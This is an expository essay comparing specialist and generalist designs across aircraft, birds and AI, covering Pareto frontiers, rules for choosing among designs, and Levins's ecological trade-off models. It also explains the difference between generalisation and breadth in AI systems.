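# Specialisation and performance across many requirements in machines, organisms and AI systems

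## Requirements, specialists and generalists

Almost every design has to meet several requirements at once. A delivery van has to be roomy, cheap to run and easy to mend, and an animal has to find food, escape predators and breed. Improving one trait often makes another worse, so biologists and engineers have both had to ask what makes one design better than another. The question also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where some people hold that AI will stay narrow because engineers only build machines that excel at narrow jobs. Flight is a convenient first example because engineering and evolution have both produced flyers, and the results have little in common.

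The A350-1000ULR is an airliner that Airbus is developing for the Australian airline Qantas. In July 2026, one flew 23,155 km nonstop from Melbourne to Toulouse in 24 hours and 24 minutes. Airways' *Airbus Says Qantas A350-1000ULR Sets Airliner Distance Record* reports that the flight earned a Guinness record for commercial airliners. Airbus (2026) credits the range mainly to an additional fuel tank in the rear of the aircraft. In service, each aircraft will have 238 seats. A sister model, the A350-900ULR, can weigh 280 tonnes at take-off, according to Airbus' *Ultra Long Range A350 XWB goes the distance* (2018).

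A willow warbler weighs less than 10 grams. In *Ten grams and 13,000 km on the wing*, Sokolovskis, Bianco and colleagues (2018) used tiny light loggers to track three males from the far northeast of Russia. The birds left between 17 and 21 August 2016, travelled more than 13,000 km, and reached their last recorded wintering sites, in Tanzania and Mozambique, between 20 November and 17 December. Early on they averaged 178 to 286 km a day, which the A350 covered in eleven to eighteen minutes. But the warblers did not need an airport, and they probably flew for only a quarter to a third of each day, spending much of the rest feeding and resting. Songbirds like these inherit the direction and rough duration of their first migration.

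A warbler can land on a branch, refuel on insects, heal a torn wing and reproduce, none of which an A350 can do. But a warbler cannot carry a passenger, and it takes months to make a trip that takes a day by airline. Even performance on long flights depends on whether it is measured by distance or time. The US Geological Survey's *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record* describes a four-month-old shorebird that flew 8,425 miles (about 13,560 km) from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without stopping, the longest non-stop flight on record for any animal. The A350 flew about 70% farther than the godwit, but the godwit stayed in the air almost eleven times as long.

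Insect flight involves several separate abilities. *Bridging Biology and Engineering*, a 2026 paper on very small drones, lists endurance, manoeuvrability, load lifting and dispersal among those that vary between species, and links them to differences in muscle type, metabolic fuel and oxygen supply.

### Requirement, metric and constraint

A *requirement* is something a design must do or be, such as fly far, survive damage or be cheap to repair. NASA's engineering glossary defines the word more strictly, as a "shall" statement with numbers in it. A wish not yet put in that form is only an expectation. The looser sense suits organisms better because they have no written specifications.

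A *metric* is a measured quantity that stands for a requirement, such as distance flown per joule. One requirement can have several metrics, as the godwit and the A350 showed. NASA, for example, uses measures of effectiveness, which are typically qualitative, to describe what the customer hopes for, and expects each to have two or more measures of performance, which are numbers.

A metric can also improve because the designer relaxed another requirement. The Melbourne flight set its distance record with 13 people aboard an aircraft that will have 238 seats, and Airways warns that the record does not establish the aircraft's range with a full commercial load.

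A *constraint* is a limit a design must respect, as opposed to a quantity to make as large or small as possible. Wong, Baliga and Harvey (2026), in *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers*, describe how engineers set up such a problem. They pick design variables x, for instance the span and area of a wing. They pick an objective function f(x), for instance the fuel the aircraft burns. They then state the limits as constraint functions, and the problem in its usual notation becomes:

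minimise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0

A typical limit for a wing would be an aspect ratio (the square of the span divided by the area) below 10. A wing that breaks the limit is rejected, however little fuel it burns. Within the limit, a wing with an aspect ratio of 6 is better than one with 9 only if it burns less fuel.

The same quantity can be a goal in one problem and a constraint in another. The economist Herbert Simon gave the example of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories between two bounds. Here cost is the goal and nutrition is the constraint. A hospital cook with a fixed budget might instead treat cost as the constraint and look for the most nourishing menu.

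Distance works the same way for the A350. Every extra kilometre counts in a record attempt, but for Qantas distance is closer to a threshold. The airline intends flights of up to 21 hours and 40 minutes, and the test programme called for 23 hours between leaving one parking stand and reaching the next, which leaves room for holding, diversion and taxiing. An aircraft that could fly for 30 hours would serve the Sydney to London route no better and would probably be heavier.

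### Specialist and generalist

A *specialist* is a design that does very well on a few requirements or tasks and poorly on the rest. A *generalist* does acceptably on many.

Whether something counts as a specialist or a generalist depends heavily on which requirements are listed. If the list includes feeding, healing, breeding and landing on whatever surface is available, the A350 is an extreme specialist. An airline's list would include cabin pressure, cargo, night flying, noise limits and turnaround time, and on that list the A350 looks like a competent generalist while the warbler fails nearly every item. Neither flyer is at least as good as the other on every metric, so neither Pareto-dominates the other.

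Aircraft also differ in how many requirements they combine. Harvey, de Croon and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from natural flight for aviation*, mention airliners that carry hundreds of people from New York to Singapore, multi-rotor drones that inspect the inside of nuclear reactor buildings, and fighters that take off vertically and then fly faster than sound. Such fighters meet two requirements that few other aircraft are designed to meet together.

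### How evolution and engineering differ as design processes

An engineer optimising a wing has a known target and stopping point, but natural selection does not. Wong and colleagues stress that a trait need only be sufficient for survival and reproduction to be passed on, and they quote an 1857 letter in which Darwin called organisms "not perfect, only perfect enough to struggle with their competitors". Selection also acts on the whole animal, so a bird's wing has to be compatible with nesting, parental care and courtship. Even within flight, stability and manoeuvrability can favour opposite changes in wing shape. Conditions also change, so a trait that helped an ancestor may harm its descendants.

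One should therefore be careful with the popular idea that nature has already found the best answer. *Nature as a Source of Inspiration*, a paper on the structure of the Sydney Opera House, comes close to this idea when it says that organisms must be efficient to survive and do not waste energy, whereas a building has no such need. The contrast with buildings seems fair, but the claim about organisms is too strong if selection only requires them to be good enough to outlast their competitors. Wong and colleagues point to research on the wings of lacewings and their relatives that found little evidence of optimisation for flight.

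Evolution must also start from what already exists. All birds inherited a body plan with two forelimbs and two hindlimbs, and their wings are modified forelimbs. Every intermediate form had to survive and breed. Small proto-wings could not have provided the flight control of a modern bird, so they presumably helped in some other way, perhaps together with the legs. Engineers can use a computer search to move from one wing to a very different one through designs that would never fly. They can also learn from the failed designs, whereas an animal that dies before breeding passes on nothing to later generations.

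Birds, bats and insects use the same flapping wings to stay up, move forward and steer. According to Harvey and colleagues, aircraft designers gave these jobs to separate parts: a rigid wing for lift, a propeller or jet for thrust, and movable surfaces for control. This was the wholesale change that mattered most for aviation. It removed a limit on size, because flapping becomes impractical at very large wingspans, where the loads on the moving wing grow too high. The largest aircraft are far larger than any known animal, living or extinct, though the smallest flying insects are smaller than any aircraft.

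Organisms and aircraft differ just as much in their materials and energy. An organism builds itself from compounds it can make near body temperature and runs on energy it can collect. An aircraft can be built from smelted metal and run on refined fuel. According to Airbus, the A350-900ULR's modified fuel system holds 24,000 litres more than the standard version. Willow warblers carry very little fat in the first phase of their autumn migration and feed along the way.

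A bird must also carry things that an aircraft need not. The warbler grew from a single cell, and it carries the weight of a gut, an immune system and reproductive organs. The A350 has no equivalent because factories, runways, refineries and maintenance crews do those jobs from outside. An engineer can drop a requirement or hand it to someone else, which makes the two hard to compare. The airliner alone is far less complete than the warbler, but if its airports and factories are included, it is a far larger system than any bird.

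Castle, Stock and Gorochowski (2024), in *Engineering is evolution*, argue, however, that design and evolution follow the same cycle: produce variants, test them, keep the better ones and repeat. They classify every design method by how many variants a designer can test at once and how many rounds of testing there are, and multiply the two numbers to get what they call exploratory power. Blind trial and error needs an enormous amount of exploratory power, but an engineer with good theory needs little because prior knowledge rules out most of the bad options before testing.

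Castle and colleagues use the example of a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on. Finding the best one by pure chance means searching about 10^60 sequences, but about a tenth of random sequences 100 letters long show some promoter activity, so a barely adequate promoter is easy to find by chance. They acknowledge that natural evolution, unlike a human designer, has no intent, meaning no long-term goal.

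Different kinds of search can reach the same solution to a problem, so intent may matter less than one would think. The architect Antoni Gaudí found shapes for his buildings by hanging weights from ropes and letting gravity settle them, and *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* reports that architects using computers later arrived at virtually identical forms.

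Birds and airliners, though, have to meet different requirements, so evolution and engineering would produce different flyers even if both searched perfectly. When a bird does worse than an aircraft on some metric, there are at least two possible explanations, and the metric alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Evolution may have missed a better wing, or the bird may be sacrificing performance on that metric for something else it needs.

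### Two senses of "general" in AI

People who discuss AI use the word "general" for two different properties. In machine learning, *generalisation* is performance on cases that were not in the training data. *Breadth* is the range of tasks a system can do.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could generalise but lacked breadth. Go allows so many positions that a serious game soon reaches one that nobody has played before, and AlphaGo handled such positions better than the best humans. But it could not play chess or write a letter. By contrast, a stored list of answers to old exam questions in fifty subjects is broad but useless for any new question. The prediction that AI will stay narrow is about breadth, so AlphaGo's skill in unfamiliar positions is no evidence against it.

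In *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set out a plan for finding out whether the record of birds and aircraft could inform such a prediction. The group listed 32 candidate problems that both evolution and engineers have faced, from hovering and jumping to liver function and storing energy. For each one, it wanted to know how long engineers took to match evolution's best design and then to double its performance, and how efficient the first matching designs were. The more similar the answers were across problems, the more strongly the group would expect AI to follow the same pattern.

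The plan included no results, and most of its questions concern a single measure of performance, sometimes per unit of energy or mass. An aircraft can outperform a bird on such a measure and still be unable to do most of what the bird does. Two questions therefore need separate answers: how to rank designs when many requirements count, and whether an intelligence built by engineers must be narrow.

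## Pareto frontiers and trade-offs between designs

Some comparisons between designs need no judgement about which requirement matters most. If one van carries more than another, goes further and is worse at nothing else on the list, any buyer who cares only about that list should prefer it. *Pareto dominance* is the formal version of this idea. Write the scores of design a on m metrics as a₁, …, aₘ, with every metric arranged so that more is better. Then a dominates b if

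aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every metric i, and aⱼ > bⱼ for at least one metric j.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible designs that no other feasible design dominates. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, use the same definition with the inequalities reversed, because they minimise every metric, as one would with cost. Dominance is only a partial order, meaning that in many pairs of designs neither dominates the other.

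Suppose a delivery firm is choosing among seven electric vans that cost the same. The table lists them by payload, and its numbers are invented.

| Van | Payload (kg) | Range (km) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1,200 | 150 | on the frontier |
| V | 1,100 | 140 | dominated by U |
| T | 1,000 | 330 | on the frontier |
| S | 900 | 380 | on the frontier |
| R | 700 | 350 | dominated by S |
| Q | 600 | 470 | on the frontier |
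| P | 400 | 500 | on the frontier |

With two metrics, the firm can find the Pareto frontier in one pass down the sorted list. Each van carries less than the ones above it, so it stays on the frontier only if it has a longer range than all of them. V has a shorter range than U, and R has a shorter range than S, so the firm can eliminate both. Five vans remain, and the firm cannot rank them by payload and range alone.

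### The slope as an exchange rate

Each step along the frontier from P to U increases payload and reduces range. Going from P to Q gains 200 kg and loses 30 km, which is 0.15 km per kilogram. The loss per kilogram rises to 0.30 km from Q to S, 0.50 km from S to T and 0.90 km from T to U. These rates are the slope of the frontier, which serves as an exchange rate between the two metrics. The rate varies along the frontier, so an extra kilogram of payload reduces range more for a van that already carries a lot than for one that carries little.

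If designs vary continuously, the slope is a derivative. Emmerich and Deutz give the condition that holds at a frontier design when no constraint gets in the way. For two metrics f₁ and f₂, there are weights λ₁ and λ₂, neither negative and adding up to 1, such that

λ₁∇f₁ + λ₂∇f₂ = 0.

The gradient ∇f measures how a metric f changes with a small change in each design variable. If both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, are positive, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so any small change that improves one metric worsens the other. Raising f₁ by one unit lowers f₂ by λ₁/λ₂ units.

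Real exchange rates can be less smooth than this. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, calculated the frontier between stiffness and amount of material for three layouts of a small truss, with two, four and eight bars. Within one layout, halving the material halves the stiffness, at least until some bars reach the minimum allowed thickness. But as the amount of material decreases, the best layout changes from eight bars to four and later changes again, and at each change a tiny reduction in material causes a sudden loss of stiffness.

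### Slack, and frontiers that move

If the firm swaps van S for van T, it moves along the frontier, gaining 100 kg and losing 50 km. The A350's record flight was roughly this kind of move, as it carried fewer passengers to fly farther.

If the firm swaps R for S, by contrast, it gains 200 kg and 30 km and gives up nothing on the list. R had *slack*, which is the distance between an actual design and the frontier.

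Now suppose a new battery stores 20% more energy for the same weight and price, raising every van's range by a fifth, to 456 km for S. This moves the frontier, so a van S with the old battery now has slack even though the van hasn't changed.

These cases are hard to tell apart in practice because people see only the designs that have been tried, not all the feasible ones. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for better harnesses, the software around a language model that lets it work as an agent. On one benchmark, the early rounds produced two harnesses, each better on one of two objectives, which looked like a trade-off. By the last round, a single harness was best on both. Someone could presumably have written that harness at the start, in which case the early pair had slack.

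Whether a gain counts as using up slack or shifting the frontier also depends on which designs the analyst treats as feasible. An eight-bar truss shifts the frontier for an engineer who had considered only four-bar trusses, but uses up slack for one who had allowed all three layouts from the start. De Weer and colleagues warn that a search by small steps can get stuck on the frontier of one layout, because no small change turns one layout into another.

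Claiming a *hard trade-off* therefore takes more than a downward slope in a plot. It requires showing that no design of a stated class can exceed the limit, with a proof of the kind control theory sometimes provides, or at least a good physical argument. A plot of existing designs shows only that no one has exceeded the limit yet.

The opposite mistake is to argue that two requirements can't conflict because both have improved for decades. Better technology can improve both without removing the trade-off between them. Suppose a design's scores x and y must add up to T, a total set by the technology of the day. Early on, T is 10 and makers split it evenly, giving (5, 5). Twenty years later, T is 16 and they build (8, 8). Both scores have risen by 60% and they correlate perfectly over time. Yet a maker in the later year who wants x = 10 has to accept y = 6, because each extra unit of x still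 means one less unit of y.

Differences in budget can also hide a trade-off among designs of the same year. An expensive van may beat a cheap one on both payload and range because its maker spent more on both. Measuring the trade-off requires comparing designs with the same technology and budget, or asking how much range a designer today would have to give up for more payload. A joint rise in both measures is poor evidence for or against a trade-off.

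### Choosing one design

The firm wants to buy one of the five undominated vans. The most common rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each metric by a weight, adds the results and picks the van with the highest total. The buyer chooses the weights, which set an exchange rate between the metrics. If the firm would give up 0.4 km of range for a kilogram of payload, it can score each van as range plus 0.4 times payload. S then gets 740, T gets 730 and Q gets 710. S scores highest because going from Q to S gives up 0.30 km of range per kilogram of payload gained, which is less than the firm's limit of 0.4, while going from S to T gives up 0.50 km, which is more.

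If every weight is positive, a weighted sum never picks a dominated design, because the dominating design would have a higher total. But it can miss undominated ones. Take three designs scored on two metrics:

A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10), C = (4, 4).

Design A scores 10 on the first metric and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. None dominates another, because each beats every other on one metric and loses on the other. If the first metric has weight w and the second 1 − w, the weighted totals are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 4 for C. A's and B's totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, and C never has the highest total.

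C lies below the straight line from A to B. A design at (6, 6) would lie above it and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term *supported* for a frontier point that maximises some weighted sum, and *unsupported* for one that maximises none.

Unsupported points can make up nearly all of a frontier. *SURF* (2026) tested weighted sums on two frontiers that bend the wrong way for them, one a quarter circle. Evenly spaced weights found only the two end points of each. The Chebyshev rule found 16 distinct points. It takes the best available score on each metric as the ideal and picks the design whose largest weighted shortfall from that ideal is smallest. With equal weights, A and B each fall short of the ideal (10, 10) by 10 on one metric, while C falls short by 6 on both, so the rule picks C.

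A minimum threshold of 3 on both metrics also selects C, because A and B fail. If the thresholds are raised to 5, no design passes. If they are low, several designs may pass, perhaps including dominated ones. For example, a firm that wants at least 500 kg and 350 km keeps van R on its shortlist along with Q and S. The usual remedy is to set thresholds on all the metrics but one and maximise the last. If the firm requires 350 km and then maximises payload, it gets S. De Weer and colleagues state the theorem behind this method: suitable thresholds can recover any design on the frontier, whatever the frontier's shape.

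The third common rule multiplies the scores, which gives A and B 0 and C 16. Changing the units doesn't change the ranking. Measuring payload in tonnes instead of kilograms, for example, divides every van's product by 1,000, whereas a weighted sum would need new weights. However, moving the zero point can change the ranking. Adding 10 points to every score turns A into (20, 10), with a product of 200, and C into (14, 14), with a product of 196, so A now ranks above C. The rule therefore suits quantities with a natural zero, such as distance, better than ratings on an arbitrary scale.

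The weighted sum is still right for a buyer who would swap the two metrics one for one, because A's 10 points are worth more to that buyer than C's 8. The case for C also assumes that one machine must do both jobs. A firm that can send each job to the right machine would do better with one A and one B, which together offer 10 on each metric, than with two Cs, which offer 8. The generalist is worth choosing despite its lower scores when the jobs can't be divided, or when running two machines costs too much.

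The choice of weights can greatly change a ranking. The 1985 *Places Rated Almanac* scored 329 metropolitan areas of the United States on nine variables, including climate, housing and health care, and ranked them by adding the scores with equal weights. *Analysis of data from the Places Rated Almanac* (1987) presents alternatives to that ranking. *Fast Linear Expected-Time Algorithms for Computing Maxima and Convex Hulls* (Bentley, Clarkson and Levine, 1993) reports that changing the weights can put any of 134 cities first and any of 150 last. The published winner came first partly because of the choice to weight the variables equally.

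### From economics to engineering design

Pareto dominance is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Francis Edgeworth described the idea earlier, and some writers call it Edgeworth-Pareto dominance. In economics, each "metric" is the welfare of one person, and an arrangement is efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Economists had a good reason to stop at the frontier, because choosing a point on it means deciding how much one person's gain is worth relative to another's loss. Engineers apply the same idea to the metrics of a single design. Choosing a point is then less contentious, because a buyer can at least say how much of one metric they would give up to improve another.

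*ParetoChat* credits Lotfi Zadeh with the weighted-sum method, in 1963. It requires the buyer to state preferences before the search begins. The alternative is to find the whole frontier first, then choose after seeing how much of one goal must be given up to gain on another. According to Emmerich and Deutz, algorithms that do this by evolving a population of designs spread along the frontier appeared in the 1990s, and the field grew quickly after the first book on them came out in 2001. Researchers now plot frontiers of cost and accuracy for AI agents.

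Practice has changed less than theory. De Weer and colleagues reviewed topology optimisation, in which a computer calculates where to put material in a structure, and found that most published frontiers still come from weighted sums or thresholds. Their own calculations produced frontiers with gaps and inward bends, and weighted sums missed parts of them, although the literature often shows these frontiers as smooth curves that weighted sums can trace completely.

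### How many designs survive

Dominance is most useful when it eliminates most of the candidates, and it eliminates fewer as the list of metrics grows. The effect is easy to calculate if scores are random, independent across metrics and free of ties. Let Eₖ(n) be the expected number of undominated designs among n designs on k metrics. With one metric only the best design survives, so E₁(n) = 1. For more metrics,

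Eₖ(n) = Eₖ₋₁(1)/1 + Eₖ₋₁(2)/2 + … + Eₖ₋₁(n)/n.

The reasoning is the same as for the list of vans. Suppose the designs are sorted from best to worst on the last metric. The design in position u is worse on that metric than the u − 1 designs above it and better than all those below, so only the designs above can dominate it. It survives if none of them dominates it on the other k − 1 metrics, which has probability Eₖ₋₁(u)/u. Adding these probabilities over all positions gives the expected number of survivors.

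For three designs on two metrics the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. On three metrics it is 1 + 1.5/2 + 1.83/3, or about 2.36. For 1,000 designs it gives:

| Metrics | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected undominated designs out of 1,000 | 7.5 | 29 | 76 | 157 | 401 | 765 |

Dominance eliminates more than 99% of the designs when they are compared on two metrics, but fewer than a quarter when they are compared on ten. These designs have random scores and have not been optimised for any metric. Simulations agree reasonably well with the recurrence. Bentley and colleagues generated random sets of 65,536 points and found an average of 13.2 undominated points on two metrics and 881.6 on five, compared with 11.7 and 833 from the recurrence.

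Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, showed that as the number of designs n grows, nearly every design is dominated if the number of metrics stays clearly below the natural logarithm of n, and hardly any is if it stays clearly above. For 1,000 designs the logarithm is about 6.9, so seven metrics is a fair rule of thumb for when dominance stops being much help in ruling out designs, although the table shows that the change is gradual at that size. The threshold rises by only 2.3 metrics for every tenfold increase in the number of designs.

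Coarse scores raise the limit more. If each metric is a pass or a fail with even odds, then by the same theorem, the limit for 1,000 designs is about 20 metrics. This counts a design as beaten when another matches it on every metric.

Real metrics are rarely independent. *On the probability of a Pareto record* (Fill and Sun, 2024) shows that with two or more metrics, the expected number of undominated designs among n designs can be anywhere from 1 to n, depending on how the metrics are related. It is 1 when all the metrics rise and fall together, because one design is then best on every metric. It is n when every design's scores add up to the same total, because a design can then gain on one metric only by losing on another.

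*Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions* (Shang and Kitsuregawa, 2013) studies cases near the second extreme. It concerns database searches, such as looking for a hotel that is both cheap and close to the beach when hotels in good locations tend to cost more. Its model amounts to spreading designs evenly over all combinations of non-negative scores that add up to no more than a fixed total. Of 1,000 such designs, about 55 are undominated on two metrics and 242 on three, compared with 7.5 and 29 when scores are independent. Dominance therefore rules out the fewest designs when requirements compete for the same resources, which is when a designer most needs help. It rules out many more when some designs are better made than others.

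### Can any design be called optimal?

Van V has less payload and range than van U, but suppose it has more cup holders than any other van. Adding cup holders to the list of metrics means that no van dominates V any more. A design that is strictly best on one metric can't be dominated, however bad it is on the rest. Adding a metric also never pushes a design off the frontier, unless that design tied with another on every earlier metric. A sceptic can therefore object that "Pareto optimal" means little, because any design can qualify if its defender keeps looking for metrics.

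This criticism is right about the word "optimal". On ten metrics, 765 of 1,000 random designs would count as optimal, because a design only has to be undominated, meaning that no rival is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Being undominated does not by itself make a design good.

Frontiers are still useful despite this trick, because it depends on choosing the metric after seeing the design. If the firm writes down its requirements first, and each metric has to stand for one of them, cup holders won't be on the list, but repair time might be. Suppose R takes two hours to repair and every other van takes at least five. A delivery firm loses money while a van is in the workshop, so repair time is a legitimate metric and R belongs on the frontier after all. Compared with S, R gives up 200 kg and 30 km to save at least three hours per repair, and the firm can work out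 whether that is worthwhile. Choosing V would make sense only for a buyer willing to give up 100 kg and 10 km for cup holders.

Organisms have no written requirements, so researchers are more tempted to invent a metric afterwards and need testable predictions to guard against this. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) derives the shape that measured traits should form if a few tasks trade off: a line for two tasks or a triangle for three, sometimes with mildly curved edges, however many traits are measured. If species' traits formed no such shape, that would be evidence against the proposed tasks.

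## When organisms specialise and what generality costs them

Multiplying scores can favour a generalist that a weighted sum would not. A buyer can choose either rule, but for an organism the rule depends on the environment, and the ecologist Richard Levins worked out how in the 1960s. *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of how many hosts pathogens can infect, traces this work to a puzzle. Environments vary everywhere and a generalist can use more of them, so if generality had no disadvantages, generalists should have displaced specialists long ago.

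### Levins's fitness sets

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, considered a species that encounters two kinds of environment. Each possible phenotype, or set of bodily traits, has a fitness W₁ in the first environment and W₂ in the second, so it can be plotted as a point on those two axes. These points form the *fitness set*. Its upper right edge is a Pareto frontier, with fitness in each environment as the metrics.

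If this edge bulges outwards, a generalist lies above the straight line between the two specialists, and ecologists call the trade-off weak. If it bends inwards, the generalist lies below the line and the trade-off is strong. In Levins's model, each phenotype has one best environment, and its fitness falls as conditions move away from it. The edge bulges outwards when the two environments are similar relative to the range of conditions a single phenotype tolerates, and it bends inwards as they diverge. If fitness follows a bell curve and both environments are equally common, the phenotype with the highest average fitness is exactly halfway between the two specialists as long as the environments are at most two standard deviations apart. Beyond that, two phenotypes tie for the highest average, one on each side of the middle.

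The outcome also depends on how an organism meets the two environments. Let p be the fraction of the environment that is of the first kind. An animal that forages over many small patches meets both kinds during its life, so its fitness is the average:

pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂

If whole generations live through either a wet year or a dry one, the population multiplies by W₁ in some years and by W₂ in others. Its long-run growth per generation is then:

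W₁ᵖ × W₂¹⁻ᵖ

Under this second rule, one terrible year can cancel the gains of many good ones. The invented numbers below are offspring per parent, with wet and dry conditions equally common. The dry specialist has the wet specialist's numbers with wet and dry swapped.

| Population | Wet | Dry | Growth with patches averaged | Growth per year with wet and dry years in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
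| Wet specialist | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Generalist, strong trade-off | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Generalist, weak trade-off | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half wet and half dry specialists | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

If the trade-off is weak, the generalist does better than the specialists whether patches average out or years alternate. If it is strong, the specialists do better when patches average out but much worse when years alternate. After ten alternating years, a population of wet specialists has grown about 7.6-fold and a population of generalists 110-fold.

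The mixed population in the last row beats the strong-trade-off generalist even in alternating years, because half of its members do well whatever the weather. This works only if each generation starts with equal numbers of the two types, for example because every parent has offspring of both. If the two types bred true, each would grow at its own rate of 1.22 a year and the generalist would overtake them. Levins therefore predicted three outcomes: a single intermediate type if the trade-off is weak, specialists on the more common environment if it is strong and conditions average out, and a mixture of types if it is strong and conditions change over time.

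Levins got much the same answer from a second model. In it, a species has a fixed total of fitness, say ten units, to spread over its environments, and conditions are wet 70% of the time. If conditions average out, putting all ten units into wet conditions is best and gives 7, while putting seven into wet and three into dry gives 5.8. If the species has to survive every year, putting everything into wet conditions gives zero, and the seven-three split gives 5.4, the highest possible. Levins trusted a conclusion more when models with different unrealistic assumptions led to it. He concluded here that uncertain conditions broaden the range a species can live in, while conditions that are varied but certain lead to specialisation.

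### When a species changes its own environment

Levins's method assumes that a phenotype's fitness doesn't depend on what the rest of the population is doing. Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2004), in *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes*, point out that looking for an optimum generally fails when this assumption is false. Even when the assumption holds, a population facing a strong trade-off may end up as the worse of the two specialists, because small steps towards the better one would at first lower its fitness.

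Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2006) showed how much the assumption matters in *The Evolution of Resource Specialization through Frequency-Dependent and Frequency-Independent Mechanisms*, using a model of a consumer that eats two kinds of food. When most consumers specialise on the first food, the second becomes abundant, and a rare type that is better at catching it thrives. A population can therefore evolve towards being a generalist even when the trade-off is strong, a case in which Levins's method predicts specialisation. Once it has done so, it can split into two types that each specialise on one food.

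This happened when the trade-off affected finding or capturing food. When it affected the time spent chasing or handling prey, or the efficiency of turning food into offspring, Levins's predictions held. Specialising in those ways doesn't change the proportions in which consumers eat the two foods, so no underused food builds up for a rare type to exploit.

### Measuring the cost in the laboratory

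All these models assume a trade-off, and experiments can check whether one exists by testing whether a generalist does worse than a specialist in the specialist's own environment. Showing that the specialist does worse elsewhere is not enough, because a specialist can lose abilities even when keeping them would be no disadvantage. For example, a population that lives on barley and never meets wheat may lose the ability to feed on wheat through mutations that make no difference on barley. A generalist that kept both abilities would then do just as well on barley as the specialist.

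*Effective specialist or jack of all trades?* reports on populations of a crop pest raised on wheat only, on barley only, or on the two in alternation. The barley populations became better at living on barley than the ancestral stock, but the wheat populations did not measurably improve on wheat. After 45 generations, and again after 60, the wheat populations did worse on barley than the alternating ones. The barley populations did as well on wheat as the alternating ones. So only specialising on wheat came with worse performance on the other crop, and even that is hard to see as a trade-off of adaptation, since the wheat populations had not clearly adapted to wheat.

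*Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite* describes a similar experiment with a single-celled parasite and four lines of hosts, each descended from one female. Parasites that had evolved on a mixture of hosts, or on different hosts in turn, had an average infectivity of 63.5%, compared with 58.5% for parasites that had evolved on a single host line. The standard errors were 2.6 and 1.9 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence that generalists had an advantage. The experimenters think specialists became less infective on other hosts because the genes that helped on one host did harm on another. Harmful mutations are a less likely explanation, because they had little time to build up in so few generations. The averages cover all hosts, so they don't show whether the generalists did worse than each specialist on that specialist's own host, which is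 the disadvantage that Levins's theory requires.

*Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes in yeast* reports that many other studies have looked for a trade-off between generality and performance and found none. Some may have measured the wrong aspects of performance, but generalists could also be rare without any such trade-off, because specialists evolve faster. As the title indicates, changing conditions helped the yeast reach broadly effective adaptations that were hard to find. Organisms that have not yet found such an adaptation could become more general without performing worse.

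### How a trade-off can hide behind a positive correlation

Outside the laboratory, biologists often look for trade-offs by comparing individuals. If eggs and survival compete for the same food, the birds that lay the most eggs should be the least likely to survive. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis, which pools many earlier studies, that found little or no sign of such trade-offs in many measured traits. Another meta-analysis found none at the genetic level, where genes associated with better survival were, overall, also associated with higher values of other life-history traits.

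Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong gave an explanation in 1986. Their account, which *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* describes under the name *Y model*, separates how much an individual acquires from how it divides what it has. An individual acquires resources R and puts a share b into one trait and the rest into the other. The two traits are therefore:

X = bR and Y = (1 − b)R

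Suppose b and R vary independently across individuals. Let b have mean 1/2 and variance v, and let R have mean m and variance s². The covariance of the traits, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, is the mean of their product minus the product of their means:

cov(X, Y) = E[b(1 − b)] × E[R²] − (m/2)²

The mean of b² is 1/4 + v, so the mean of b(1 − b) is 1/2 − (1/4 + v), or 1/4 − v. The mean of R² is m² + s². Putting these in gives:

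cov(X, Y) = (1/4 − v)(m² + s²) − m²/4 = s²/4 − v(m² + s²)

Individuals differ in how much they acquire, which raises or lowers both traits together and produces the term s²/4. They also differ in how they divide what they acquire, which raises one trait and lowers the other and produces the term with v.

Here are two invented populations of four birds each, which differ only in how much the amount of food varies between birds. In both, the birds find 10 units of food on average and each puts a share of either 0.4 or 0.6 into eggs, so v is 0.01.

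| Population | Food | Share to eggs | Eggs | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 7 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Unequal | 7 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Unequal | 13 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Unequal | 13 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Nearly equal | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Nearly equal | 9 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Nearly equal | 11 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Nearly equal | 11 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

In the unequal population, s² is 9 and the covariance is 9/4 − 0.01 × 109 = 1.16, which gives a correlation of about +0.35. In the nearly equal population, s² is 1 and the covariance is 1/4 − 0.01 × 101 = −0.76, which gives a correlation of about −0.60. Yet every bird in both populations faces the same trade-off, because each unit of food used for eggs leaves one less for upkeep.

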